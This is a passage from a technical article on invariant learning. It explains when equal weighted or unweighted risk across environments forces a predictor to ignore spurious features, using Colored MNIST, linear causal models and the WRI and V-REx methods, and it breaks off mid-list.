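# When equal weighted risk across environments identifies a predictor that ignores spurious features

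## Environments, spurious features and weighted risk

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making predictions that stay accurate when conditions change. A model that minimises its average training error will use any input feature that helps predict the answer, including features that correlate with the answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can score well by classifying the landscape, but then it misclassifies a cow on a beach.

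The remedy uses the fact that data often come from several sources. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. This difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, and pooling and shuffling the pictures discards this evidence. Each source is an *environment* (many papers say *domain*), a dataset with the same prediction task as the others but a different distribution. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives distinct sites, experimental regimes and time periods as typical cases. The training data record which environment each example came from, and the predictor must do well in a new environment that supplied no training data.

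*Invariant features* are the parts of the input given which the label has the same distribution in every environment. *Spurious features* are the parts whose relation to the label changes between environments, and "spurious" means only that here. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the term in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* because the label often causes the feature in these problems, and a correlation that comes from a causal link is not spurious in the usual statistical sense.

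The learner isn't told which features are spurious, so researchers look for a measurable sign that a predictor relies on them. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed comparing the predictor's average loss across environments and pushing the losses towards equality. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, proposed doing the same after reweighting the examples. If the reweighted losses are equal, does the predictor necessarily ignore the spurious features?

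### Coloured digits

The standard test case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label, which the model has to predict. Last, they colour the image red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

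Digit shape is therefore the invariant feature, and a rule that classifies shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is the spurious feature. It agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments and in 10% of test cases. Because colour is assigned using the label after the 25% noise is added, it predicts the label better than shape does during training.

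The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in an environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p_e(X,Y)}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right],$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution of inputs and labels in that environment and the loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. The ordinary way to train, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training data and pays no attention to where each example came from.

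On Colored MNIST, this almost forces ERM to use colour. With training environments of equal size, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled examples. Where colour and shape disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule follows colour and ignores shape. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network by ERM, it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where random guessing gets 50%. It presumably exceeded 85% in training by memorising individual images. With greyscale versions of the same images, ERM reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test environment, close to the 75% ceiling for shape alone.

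### What may change between environments

No method can cope with arbitrary new environments, as Krueger and colleagues point out, so every guarantee rests on an assumption about how environments may differ. Wong and colleagues split the input $X$ into an invariant part $X_{\text{inv}}$ and a spurious part $X_{\text{spu}}$, and assume that the distribution in every environment factorises as

$$p_e(X,Y) = \underbrace{p_e(X_{\text{inv}})}_{\text{may change}}\; \underbrace{p(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}})}_{\text{stays fixed}}\; \underbrace{p_e(X_{\text{spu}} \mid Y)}_{\text{may change}}.$$

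A subscript $e$ marks a factor that may differ between environments. The factor $p_e(X_{\text{inv}})$ is how often each value of the invariant features occurs. For example, one environment may have more sevens than another. The factor $p(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}})$ has no subscript because the chance of each label given the invariant features must be the same in all environments, including those the learner has never seen. In the coloured digits, this factor is the rule that assigns labels to digits, with its 25% noise. The factor $p_e(X_{\text{spu}} \mid Y)$ describes how the spurious features arise from the label, and it may change without limit, as the colouring does when it reverses at test time.

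The formula also assumes that the spurious features depend only on the label, so once the label is known, shape gives no further information about colour. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption by construction, but a dataset in which sevens tended to be green regardless of their label would violate it.

Other formal treatments differ in what they let vary across environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a basic definition that requires only that the label's distribution given the invariant features stay fixed, and that the distribution of the spurious features given the invariant ones differ in at least some environments. Their Gaussian analysis also holds the distribution of the invariant features fixed. Rosenfeld and colleagues fix the joint distribution of invariant features and label. Wong and colleagues let the frequencies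 of the invariant features vary, which makes weights necessary.

They call such a change *invariant covariate shift*. In ordinary covariate shift, the distribution of the whole input changes while the label's distribution given the whole input stays the same. Krueger and colleagues note that there is then nothing spurious to remove, since the full input already has a stable relation to the label. Invariant covariate shift makes the weaker assumption that the label's distribution given $X_{\text{inv}}$ stays the same.

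Their example is predicting a diagnosis from patient records at several hospitals. Smoking directly influences lung cancer. The share of smokers differs between hospitals, but the chance of lung cancer given that a patient smokes does not. Ordinary covariate shift would require the chance of lung cancer given everything in the record to be the same at every hospital, which is much harder to believe. For example, the record might also show whether the patient has an appointment at a cancer clinic. The appointment follows from the diagnosis, and hospitals book such appointments at different rates, so patients with the same full record would have different risks at different hospitals, even though the risk given smoking is the same.

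Colored MNIST in its original form has no invariant covariate shift, because the mix of digit shapes is the same in all three environments.

### Ignoring the spurious features, and predicting well

A predictor is *spurious-free* if its output depends only on the invariant features: $f(X) = f(X_{\text{inv}})$, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. A spurious-free predictor need not be accurate. For example, a constant predictor is spurious-free, and so is a rule that reads every digit perfectly and then gives the opposite label, which is right 25% of the time.

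The *invariant predictor* is the best of the spurious-free predictors. For the squared and logistic losses, which Wong and colleagues consider, it is the expected label given the invariant features,

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_{\text{inv}} = x_{\text{inv}}\right].$$

On the coloured digits, the predictor outputs 0.25 for the digits 0 to 4 and 0.75 for the digits 5 to 9, whatever their colour. $p(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}})$ is the same in every environment, so in all of them this function is the best predictor that ignores spurious features.

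The gap between the two definitions appears throughout this literature. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a regression on no features is invariant and nearly useless. Rosenfeld and colleagues close the gap by defining the "optimal invariant predictor" as one that recovers all the invariant features and uses them optimally. They distinguish it from the Bayes classifier, the best possible predictor for a single environment, which uses unstable features whenever those are informative. In the second training environment of Colored MNIST, the most accurate classifier follows colour and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the invariant predictor.

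The argument for accepting this drawback depends on the worst environment that the assumption allows. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the least-squares predictor puts weight 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect, and its mean squared error is about 0.9. Predicting from the cause alone has an error of 10, so the effect is well worth using by any measurement within that environment.

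The factor $p_e(X_{\text{spu}} \mid Y)$ permits an environment in which $X_2$ is one million regardless of the label. There, the predictor that uses both variables is off by roughly 909,000 on every case, while the one that uses only the cause still has a mean squared error of 10. A linear predictor that puts any non-zero weight on a spurious feature, however small, can therefore incur arbitrarily high loss if that feature takes a large enough value.

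The damage from relying on a feature with only two values, such as colour, is bounded, but the bound is high. A rule that follows colour would get every image wrong in an environment that always used the wrong colour.

A predictor that ignores spurious features also has a worst-case risk. Because the frequencies of the invariant features may shift, an allowed environment may consist almost entirely of the inputs on which the predictor's expected loss is highest. The predictor's risk can approach that loss but cannot exceed it.

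### Equal weighted risk

Write $p_i(x_{\text{inv}})$ and $p_j(x_{\text{inv}})$ for the frequencies of the invariant features in two environments $i$ and $j$. Choose a weight function $\alpha$ for the first and $\beta$ for the second such that

$$\alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\, p_i(x_{\text{inv}}) = \beta(x_{\text{inv}})\, p_j(x_{\text{inv}}) \quad \text{for every } x_{\text{inv}}.$$

The *weighted risk* is the expected loss after each example's loss has been multiplied by its weight. A predictor satisfies *weighted risk invariance* between the two environments if

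$$\mathbb{E}_{p_i}\left[\alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\, \ell(f(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_j}\left[\beta(x_{\text{inv}})\, \ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

With more than two environments, the equality has to hold for every pair.

Suppose 40% of patients smoke in one hospital and 10% in another. One option is to weight only the first hospital's patients, using the second hospital's frequencies divided by the first's. This gives smokers a weight of 0.25 and non-smokers 1.5. Wong and colleagues call this density ratio weighting. Another option is to weight each patient by how common patients of that kind are in the *other* hospital. Smokers and non-smokers then get weights of 0.1 and 0.9 in the first hospital, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. In both hospitals, the total weight is 0.04 on smokers and 0.54 on non-smokers. These totals don't sum to one, but the condition requires only that the two sides match.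 WRI, the training method that Wong and colleagues build on the condition, uses this second scheme.

The weights must depend only on the invariant features. Weighting by smoking changes the proportion of smokers in the weighted data but not the cancer rate among them. If the weights also depended on the clinic appointment, they would favour patients with the diagnosis and so change the apparent cancer rate among smokers, which has to stay fixed. The usual method of reweighting one dataset until its whole input distribution matches another's therefore does not work here.

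If the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, the weights can be constant, and the condition reduces to equal unweighted risk across environments. Krueger and colleagues introduced the V-REx penalty to encourage this equality.

Whether the condition can serve as a test for spurious features depends on two claims. The first is that every spurious-free predictor passes. Wong and colleagues prove this from the factorisation alone. For a given value of the invariant features, such a predictor has the same expected loss in every environment, and the weights make that value count equally in each. A failure therefore proves, up to sampling error and given correct weights, that the predictor uses spurious features. A pass is no evidence of accuracy, since the constant predictor and the rule that reads digits backwards both pass, so WRI minimises the ordinary training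 loss alongside its penalty for unequal weighted risks.

A safeguard must rely on the converse, that every predictor with equal weighted risks is spurious-free, but this is false without further conditions. Weights of zero satisfy the requirement on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, yet they give every predictor equal weighted risks. A similar problem arises when the environments do not differ in the relevant way. For example, if both training environments used the wrong colour 10% of the time, with the same mix of digits, a rule that followed colour would have equal risks in both.

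There are also accidental solutions, even with sensible weights and environments that do differ. Code the label, the shape class $S$ and the colour $C$ as $+1$ or $-1$, treat the two classes as equally common, and consider predictors of the form $aS + bC$ under squared loss. If $\rho_e$ is the average product of colour and label (0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments), the risk is

$$R^e = 1 - a + a^2 + b^2 + b(a-2)\rho_e.$$

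The risk depends on the environment only through the last term, which is zero when $b = 0$, meaning the predictor ignores colour, and also when $a = 2$, whatever the value of $b$. For example, the predictor $2S + C$ uses colour but has a risk of 4 in every environment, so requiring equal risks would not rule it out. Minimising the training loss would rule it out here, because the constant 0 has a risk of only 1 and the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.75.

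Recent identification results require environments that rule such cases out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) looks for the right set of invariant variables in a regression. It requires that omitting a true invariant variable break invariance across environments, that adding a spurious one introduce associations that differ between environments, and that spurious variables never exactly compensate for omitted invariant ones. Zhou and colleagues measure how far the spurious features are separated across environments. When that separation is zero, the invariant part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data, and they conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

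Wong and colleagues prove the converse for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Their proof assumes more environments than spurious dimensions and a condition called *general position*, under which the environments differ in enough independent ways to rule out accidental solutions. In an appendix, they call weighted risk invariance "a necessary and sufficient condition for spurious-free prediction". Necessity holds in general under the factorisation, but they prove sufficiency only for this linear model.

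## Equal risk without weights in a linear causal model

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which came four years before weighted risk invariance, gave conditions under which equal unweighted risks across environments ensure that a predictor ignores spurious features. The main result concerns a linear causal model in which each environment comes from an intervention on the inputs.

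### Two ways to push the risks together

For $m$ training environments, V-REx minimises the total risk plus a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right).$$

The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences in risk between environments. With $\beta = 0$ and environments of equal size, minimizing the objective is ERM. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, so does the objective for any predictor with unequal risks.

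Krueger and colleagues also give a minimax version, which minimises the worst weighted combination of the risks:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f).$$

These $\lambda$ weights apply to whole environments, unlike the weights in weighted risk invariance, which apply to single examples. If $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the combination is an ordinary weighted average, and the worst average puts all the weight on the training environment with the highest risk. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is negative, the combination is *affine*, so the weights still sum to one but some can be negative. The maximum then gives weight $\lambda_{\min}$ to every environment except the one with the highest risk. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, for example, the objective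 is twice the higher risk minus the lower one.

Under that objective, a predictor can improve its score by doing worse in the easier environment. V-REx has the same property. The derivative of its objective with respect to one environment's risk is $1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R^e - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average risk, which is negative when $R^e$ is more than $m/2\beta$ below the average. Rewarding higher risk can make sense here, since an environment is often easy because the spurious feature is especially reliable there, and a predictor that stops using the feature loses that advantage.

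The squared-loss version of the coloured digits, with predictors $aS + bC$ for shape class $S$ and colour $C$, shows the effect. The risk formula for that example gives these solutions for three training objectives:

| Objective | Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Risk, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average training risk (ERM) | $0.29S + 0.60C$ | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
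| Lowest risk in the worst training environment | $0.35S + 0.49C$ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| Lowest risk among predictors with equal risks | $0.5S$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Requiring equal risk raises the risk in both environments and more than doubles it in the second, which was the easier one. But the predictor no longer fails when the colours reverse. Minimising the risk in the worst environment achieves little, because colour is useful in both training environments.

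Negative weights help because they extrapolate beyond the training environments. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted combination of risks is the risk under the same combination of distributions. With weights of 4 and $-3$ on the two training environments, colour agrees with the label in $4 \times 80\% - 3 \times 90\% = 50\%$ of cases, so it carries no information about the label. Weights of 8 and $-7$ give 10% agreement, exactly as in the test environment. In this example, the minimax objective selects $0.5S$ for any $\lambda_{\min}$ of $-3$ or lower.

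Some extrapolations don't describe a possible environment. For example, weights of $-7$ and 8 would make colour agree with the label 160% of the time. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the combined "distributions" can contain negative probabilities. They use the minimax version mainly to explain the idea, and they found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective in practice.

### Three interventions on each input

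Theorem 1 assumes a linear structural equation model: each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus its own independent noise, which Krueger and colleagues take to be Gaussian. Write the equation for the label as

$$Y = \sum_i \gamma_i X_i + \varepsilon,$$

with $\gamma_i = 0$ for every input that is not a direct cause of $Y$. The inputs include all the direct causes, and may also include effects of the label.

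An intervention $do(X_j = x)$ sets $X_j$ to the constant $x$ and cuts its connection to whatever normally determines it. The equation for $Y$ stays the same in all environments. The predictor is linear, $f(X) = \sum_i c_i X_i$, and the loss is squared error. By the theorem, if the predictor has equal risk in a set of environments that includes three distinct interventions on each input, then $c_i = \gamma_i for every $i$. The predictor therefore recovers the causal mechanism of the label and gives zero weight to every input that is not a direct cause.

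The proof looks at the prediction error. With $\delta_i = \gamma_i - c_i$, the error is

$$Y - f(X) = \sum_i \delta_i X_i + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose at least one coefficient is wrong, so $\delta_i \neq 0$ for some $i$. Let $X_j$ be the last input with $\delta_j \neq 0$ when the variables are ordered so that causes come before their effects. Under $do(X_j = x)$, the error becomes $\delta_j x + Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the noise $\varepsilon$ and the terms for the other inputs.

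The distribution of $Z$ does not depend on $x$. Changing $X_j$ can affect only variables that come after it in the list, and the inputs among those all have $\delta_i = 0$, so they do not appear in $Z$. The risk is therefore

$$R(x) = \delta_j^2 x^2 + 2\delta_j\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\,x + \mathbb{E}[Z^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, and a quadratic that has the same value at three distinct points must be constant. Equal risk under three interventions on $X_j$ therefore requires $\delta_j^2 = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $X_j$, so no coefficient can be wrong.

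The causal predictor has equal risks because its error is $\varepsilon$, whose variance is the same in every environment. The condition therefore has exactly one solution. Krueger and colleagues adapted the argument from invariant causal prediction, an earlier method that requires the whole distribution of errors to match across environments. They showed that matching the average squared error is enough. The argument uses only means and variances, so the noise need not be Gaussian. It also allows an effect of the label to depend directly on other inputs, which the factorisation of Wong and colleagues rules out.

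The demanding assumption is that enough environments are available. Three interventions per input is a modest number for a model with five measured variables, but it is hard to see what would count as three interventions on each pixel of a photograph. Naturally occurring environments, such as hospitals, also rarely hold a variable constant for everyone.

### One cause and one effect

A model with two inputs shows what each intervention contributes. Let

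$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + n,$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. The prediction is $aX_1 + bX_2$. The cause $X_1$ is the invariant feature, the effect $X_2$ is the spurious one, and the causal predictor has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

Start with interventions on the effect. Under $do(X_2 = x)$, the error is $(1-a)X_1 + \varepsilon - bx$, so the risk is

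$$(1-a)^2\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + b^2x^2.$$

Setting $X_2$ to 1 and to $-1$ gives the same risk whatever the value of $b$, so comparing the risks in these two environments can't reveal whether the predictor uses the effect. In a third environment with $X_2 = 0$, the last term vanishes, and equal risk across all three then requires $b = 0$. Two environments are enough if their values of $X_2$ differ in absolute value. Three distinct values are always enough, even when the variables have non-zero means and the quadratic is symmetric about an unknown point.

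With $b = 0$, the risk under $do(X_1 = x)$ is $(1-a)^2x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Three distinct values of $x$ cannot all have the same square, so equal risk forces $a = 1$. The predictor $0.5X_1$, for example, ignores the spurious feature but fails the test because its error grows with the size of $X_1$. Requiring equal unweighted risk can therefore reject spurious-free predictors when the distribution of the invariant feature changes between environments.

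Interventions on $X_1$ alone would not have been enough. Without the restriction $b = 0$, the risk under $do(X_1 = x)$ is

$$(1-a-b)^2x^2 + (1-b)^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + b^2\sigma_n^2,$$

and this is the same for every $x$ whenever $a + b = 1$. If both noise variances are 1, the predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ has a risk of 0.5 in all these environments, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1. These environments give no reason to reject the effect, since its relation to the label never changes in them.

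### Why the lowest equal risk matters

Environments can also differ in how noisy a variable is, without anyone setting it to a constant. In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues analyse the same two-input model under changes of this kind. The risk is

$$(1-a-b)^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-b)^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + b^2\sigma_n^2.$$

If only $\sigma_n^2$ changes, equal risk across two environments is enough to force $b = 0$. It does not constrain $a$, so the constant zero and $3X_1$ both satisfy it. Among the predictors that satisfy it, the one with the lowest risk has $a = 1$. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ changed instead, the causal predictor itself would have unequal risks.

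Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, turn this observation into a theorem. They call a predictor an *invariant-risk predictor* if its risk is equal across environments, and a *minimal invariant-risk predictor* if no other invariant-risk predictor has a lower risk. Their theorem says that the causal predictor is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor under five assumptions:

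- The label is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise.
- The candidate predictors are linear.
- The loss is squared error.
- The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.
- No other linear predictor has a risk that is equal across environments and no higher than the causal predictor's.

They write the last assumption as a system of quadratic equations. For variables with mean zero, a predictor whose coefficients differ from the causal ones by $\delta$ has an excess risk of

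$$\delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}_e(X,X)\,\delta + 2\,\delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}_e(X,\varepsilon)$$

in environment $e$. Only $\delta = 0$ may make this quantity the same in all environments and also zero or negative. The first term measures how much the wrong coefficients cost. The second can be negative when some inputs are effects of the label, because such inputs carry information about the noise $\varepsilon$.

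This result is more general than Theorem 1. It doesn't require a particular type of intervention, and it assumes a linear equation only for the label, whereas Krueger and colleagues also assume one for each input. But once the other four assumptions hold, the fifth is equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem gives a condition to check, and the check depends on the causal model. It doesn't specify which environments are diverse enough.

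In the two-input model, the condition can hold or fail. It holds when $\sigma_n^2$ varies, because equal risk requires $b = 0$, and any value of $a$ other than 1 then gives a higher risk. It fails when only $\sigma_1^2$ varies, because the predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ has equal risk across environments and a lower risk than the causal predictor. Choosing the lowest equal risk then selects a predictor that uses the effect. Minimality rules out accidental solutions that predict badly, such as $2S + C$ on the coloured digits, but not those that predict well.

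V-REx approaches the lowest equal risk as $\beta$ grows. Let $T$ be the total risk of any predictor with equal risks. Its variance penalty is zero, so the V-REx solution must have an objective of at most $T$. If the loss is never negative, the solution's total risk is then at most $T$ and the variance of its risks is at most $T/\beta$. The variance bound shrinks to zero as $\beta$ increases, and because $T$ can be the total risk of any equal-risk predictor, the solution's total risk is at most that of the best one.

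Eastwood and colleagues use the same argument for their method. The method treats the training and test environments as random draws from one population of environments and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk, which is the level that the risk stays below with probability $\alpha$. If the risks follow a normal distribution, this quantile is their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and the multiple goes to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

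A test of the method used the two-input model, with $\sigma_1^2 = 1$, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 2$ and a different random value of $\sigma_n$ in each of 1,000 environments. With 200,000 samples per environment, the fitted coefficients approached 1 for the cause and 0 for the effect as $\alpha$ approached 1. This confirms the theory under nearly ideal conditions, but few real problems have data from 1,000 environments.

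### Any mechanism, given every intervention

Theorem 2 of Krueger and colleagues does not assume a linear model. The label may depend on its causes in any way, and the predictor may be any function that gives a probability distribution over labels for each input. The theorem requires a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which is a loss whose expected value is minimized only by predicting the true distribution. The log loss used to train most classifiers is an example. If a predictor has the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same under every possible intervention on the inputs, it must give the true distribution of the label given its causes, for every input.

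The proof first shows that the true mechanism has the same risk in every environment, since its predictions are correct in each one and, given an assumption about noise, its expected loss is the same at every input. Now suppose another predictor with equal risks gives a different answer at some input $x$. One of the environments always sets the input to $x$, and there the other predictor has a strictly higher risk than the true mechanism because the loss is strictly proper. Since each predictor's risk is the same in every environment, the other predictor is worse in all of them and does not have the lowest equal risk.

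No dataset could meet the main condition, because the set of all interventions is uncountable for continuous inputs and the second step needs an environment for every input at which a predictor might be wrong. Krueger and colleagues say they intend the theorem only to give insight into how equal risks relate to causal invariance. They also point out that ERM could fail even with all these environments, since its solution depends on how much data each one contributes. If almost all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM would still learn to use colour.

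The assumption about noise, called homoskedasticity, is that the best achievable expected loss is the same for every input. The coloured digits satisfy it because the label is wrong with probability 25% whatever the digit. Without it, the true mechanism would have a higher risk in an environment of hard inputs than in one of easy inputs, and requiring equal risks would rule it out. One could instead assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, but Krueger and colleagues find this hard to justify when the environments are interventions on the inputs.

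The same problem arises in practice, and they acknowledge that their method does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise. A model may have a high risk in one environment because it has not yet learned something it could learn, in which case extra attention to that environment helps. But the risk may also be high because the label there is partly random. Further training will not lower it then, so the only way to equalise the risks is to predict worse elsewhere. The variance penalty is the same in both cases, and it can push a model towards equally bad predictions everywhere, even for examples with little noise.

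### Colored MNIST in 2020

Krueger and colleagues compared their penalties with IRM (invariant risk minimisation), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced along with Colored MNIST. IRM looks for features for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment, and does not compare risks. They kept the training settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty. These were the accuracies, in percent:

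| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Lowest risk in the worst training environment | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The order of the methods matches the squared-loss calculation. Minimising the worst training risk is only slightly better than ERM, while all three invariance penalties lower training accuracy by more than ten points and raise accuracy on the test environment by over forty. The differences among those three are too small to rank them, given the reported uncertainties of 0.9 points for V-REx and 2.5 for IRM.

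The table also includes results that Krueger and colleagues obtained by tuning on the test set. A method would not have that information in real use, so these results are better evidence that a penalty can work than that a user could make it work. When they chose settings using only the training environments in the DomainBed benchmark suite, V-REx, IRM and ERM scored within 0.3 points of one another on a version of the same task.

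The timing of the penalty was especially important. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training without a strong penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then increasing it sharply. A penalty that is strong from the beginning pushes the network towards a constant prediction, which has equal risks, and the network learns nothing about shape. If the increase comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images. All the training losses are then nearly zero, and so nearly equal, and the penalty has almost no effect even though the network may still rely on colour.

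Eastwood and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they reran the comparison in 2022. Starting from random weights, V-REx reached 55.2% accuracy on the test environment and IRM reached 52.5%. After initial ERM training, they reached 71.6% and 69.7%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits.

Krueger and colleagues also built three variants in which the training environments differ in more than the reliability of colour. In one, the two classes have different frequencies; in another, some digits are more common than others; and in the third, the shades of red and green vary. V-REx outperformed IRM on all three with the borrowed settings. The researchers then tried 340 random combinations of settings for each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with unequal classes, 23.7% with unequal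 digits and 2.0% with unequal shades, which are low success rates for such an easy standard.

Changing the frequencies of the digits is an invariant covariate shift, and V-REx applies no weights to correct for it. Weights are unnecessary in this case because the label noise is 25% for every digit, so the invariant predictor has the same risk however often each digit occurs.

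## Inputs with unequal noise: why weights are needed

V-REx still works when the frequency of each digit changes between environments, as long as every digit has the same label noise. If some inputs are harder than others and one environment contains more of them, the invariant predictor makes more mistakes there, and V-REx penalises it for a difference that spurious features did not cause.

### Zeros and sevens

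A version of the coloured digits with only two shapes, zero and seven, shows the problem. Zeros have label 0, except for 5% with label 1. Sevens have label 1, except for 25% with label 0. Zeros are therefore the easy inputs and sevens the hard ones. Zeros make up 80% of environment 1 and 20% of environment 2.

Each label has its own colour. For every digit, 10% of images in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2 have the wrong colour for their label.

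Take the risk to be the error rate. The invariant predictor answers 0 for a zero and 1 for a seven, so its risks are

$$R^1 = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.09, \qquad R^2 = 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.21.$$

A predictor that uses colour has risks of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two environments, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap for the invariant predictor is 12 points, so the colour predictor comes closer to equal risk when the risks are unweighted.

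A third rule uses both features, answering 0 for every zero and following colour for the sevens. This is the most accurate rule in both training environments, because a seven in the colour of label 0 is more likely to have label 0 than label 1. The last column below gives the error rates in a new environment where half the images are zeros and 90% of images have the wrong colour.

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Gap (points) | New environment |
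|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (the invariant predictor) | 9% | 21% | 12 | 15% |
| Digit for zeros, colour for sevens | 6% | 17% | 11 | 47.5% |
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 10 | 90% |

Predictors with a smaller gap in training do worse when the colours reverse. V-REx never selects the digit predictor from these three, whatever the penalty coefficient $\beta$. The mixed rule has the lowest objective up to a $\beta$ of about 133, and the colour predictor has the lowest above that. The digit and colour predictors have the same average error, 15%, so any positive penalty on the variance gives colour a lower objective than digit.

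The invariant predictor's gap is the product of two differences:

$$(0.25 - 0.05) \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.12.$$

The first factor is the difference in noise between hard and easy inputs, and the second is the difference in the share of easy inputs between the environments. If either is zero, the gap is zero, so unequal noise does no harm unless the share of easy inputs also changes. The colour predictor's gap is the change in how reliable colour is, here 0.10. The colour predictor has the smaller gap whenever that change is smaller than the product of the two factors.

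The problem also arises under squared loss, not only when risk is measured by counting errors. The invariant predictor outputs 0.05 for zeros and 0.75 for sevens, and its risks are 0.0755 and 0.1595, a gap of 0.084. A predictor that outputs 0.15 or 0.85 according to colour has risks of 0.0925 and 0.1625, a smaller gap of 0.07.

### What exactly equal risks would require

None of the three predictors has equal risks, but strictly requiring equality still wouldn't rule out colour. Consider any rule that ignores colour, and let $a$ be its error rate on zeros and $b$ its error rate on sevens. Its risks are $0.8a + 0.2b$ and $0.2a + 0.8b$, which are equal only if $a = b$. Without colour, no rule can get below 25% on the sevens, so a rule with equal risks must also be wrong on at least 25% of the zeros. One way to reach 25% is to deliberately give the wrong answer for about 22% of the zeros.

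A rule that uses colour can do better. For sevens, it predicts the label associated with the colour. For zeros, it predicts 0, except that it predicts 1 for a random 21% or so of the zeros in the colour of label 0. Its error rate is 20.1% in both environments, and no other rule has a lower equal risk. The theorem of Eastwood and colleagues identifies the causal predictor as the one with the lowest equal risk, but here the predictor with the lowest equal risk uses the spurious feature. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.

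Wong and colleagues give an example with continuous features. The label is 1 when the invariant feature plus standard normal noise is positive, and 0 otherwise, so inputs with an invariant feature near zero are hard to classify. The invariant feature has mean zero in both training environments, but its standard deviation is 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The second environment therefore has many more hard inputs. The best classifier that uses only the invariant feature is wrong about 15% of the time in the first environment and about 35% in the second.

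The WRI paper reports an experiment with linear models trained on 10,000 points from each environment. V-REx did not find the invariant classifier, while WRI, the paper's own method, came closer to it. The paper also says that a predictor with equal unweighted risks would have to discard the invariant feature completely in this setting. The comparison is only an illustration, since the penalty coefficients were chosen roughly by eye to get the most invariant result from each method. The V-REx coefficient was set to 1 because larger values gave what the paper calls an absurd solution.

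### Density weights and density-ratio weights

Weights remove the difference in the mix of inputs before the comparison. Both schemes from the hospital example satisfy the matching condition $\alpha p_i = \beta p_j$, where $\beta$ is again a weight function and no longer the V-REx coefficient:

- *Density weights*, which WRI uses, are $\alpha = p_j$ and $\beta = p_i$.
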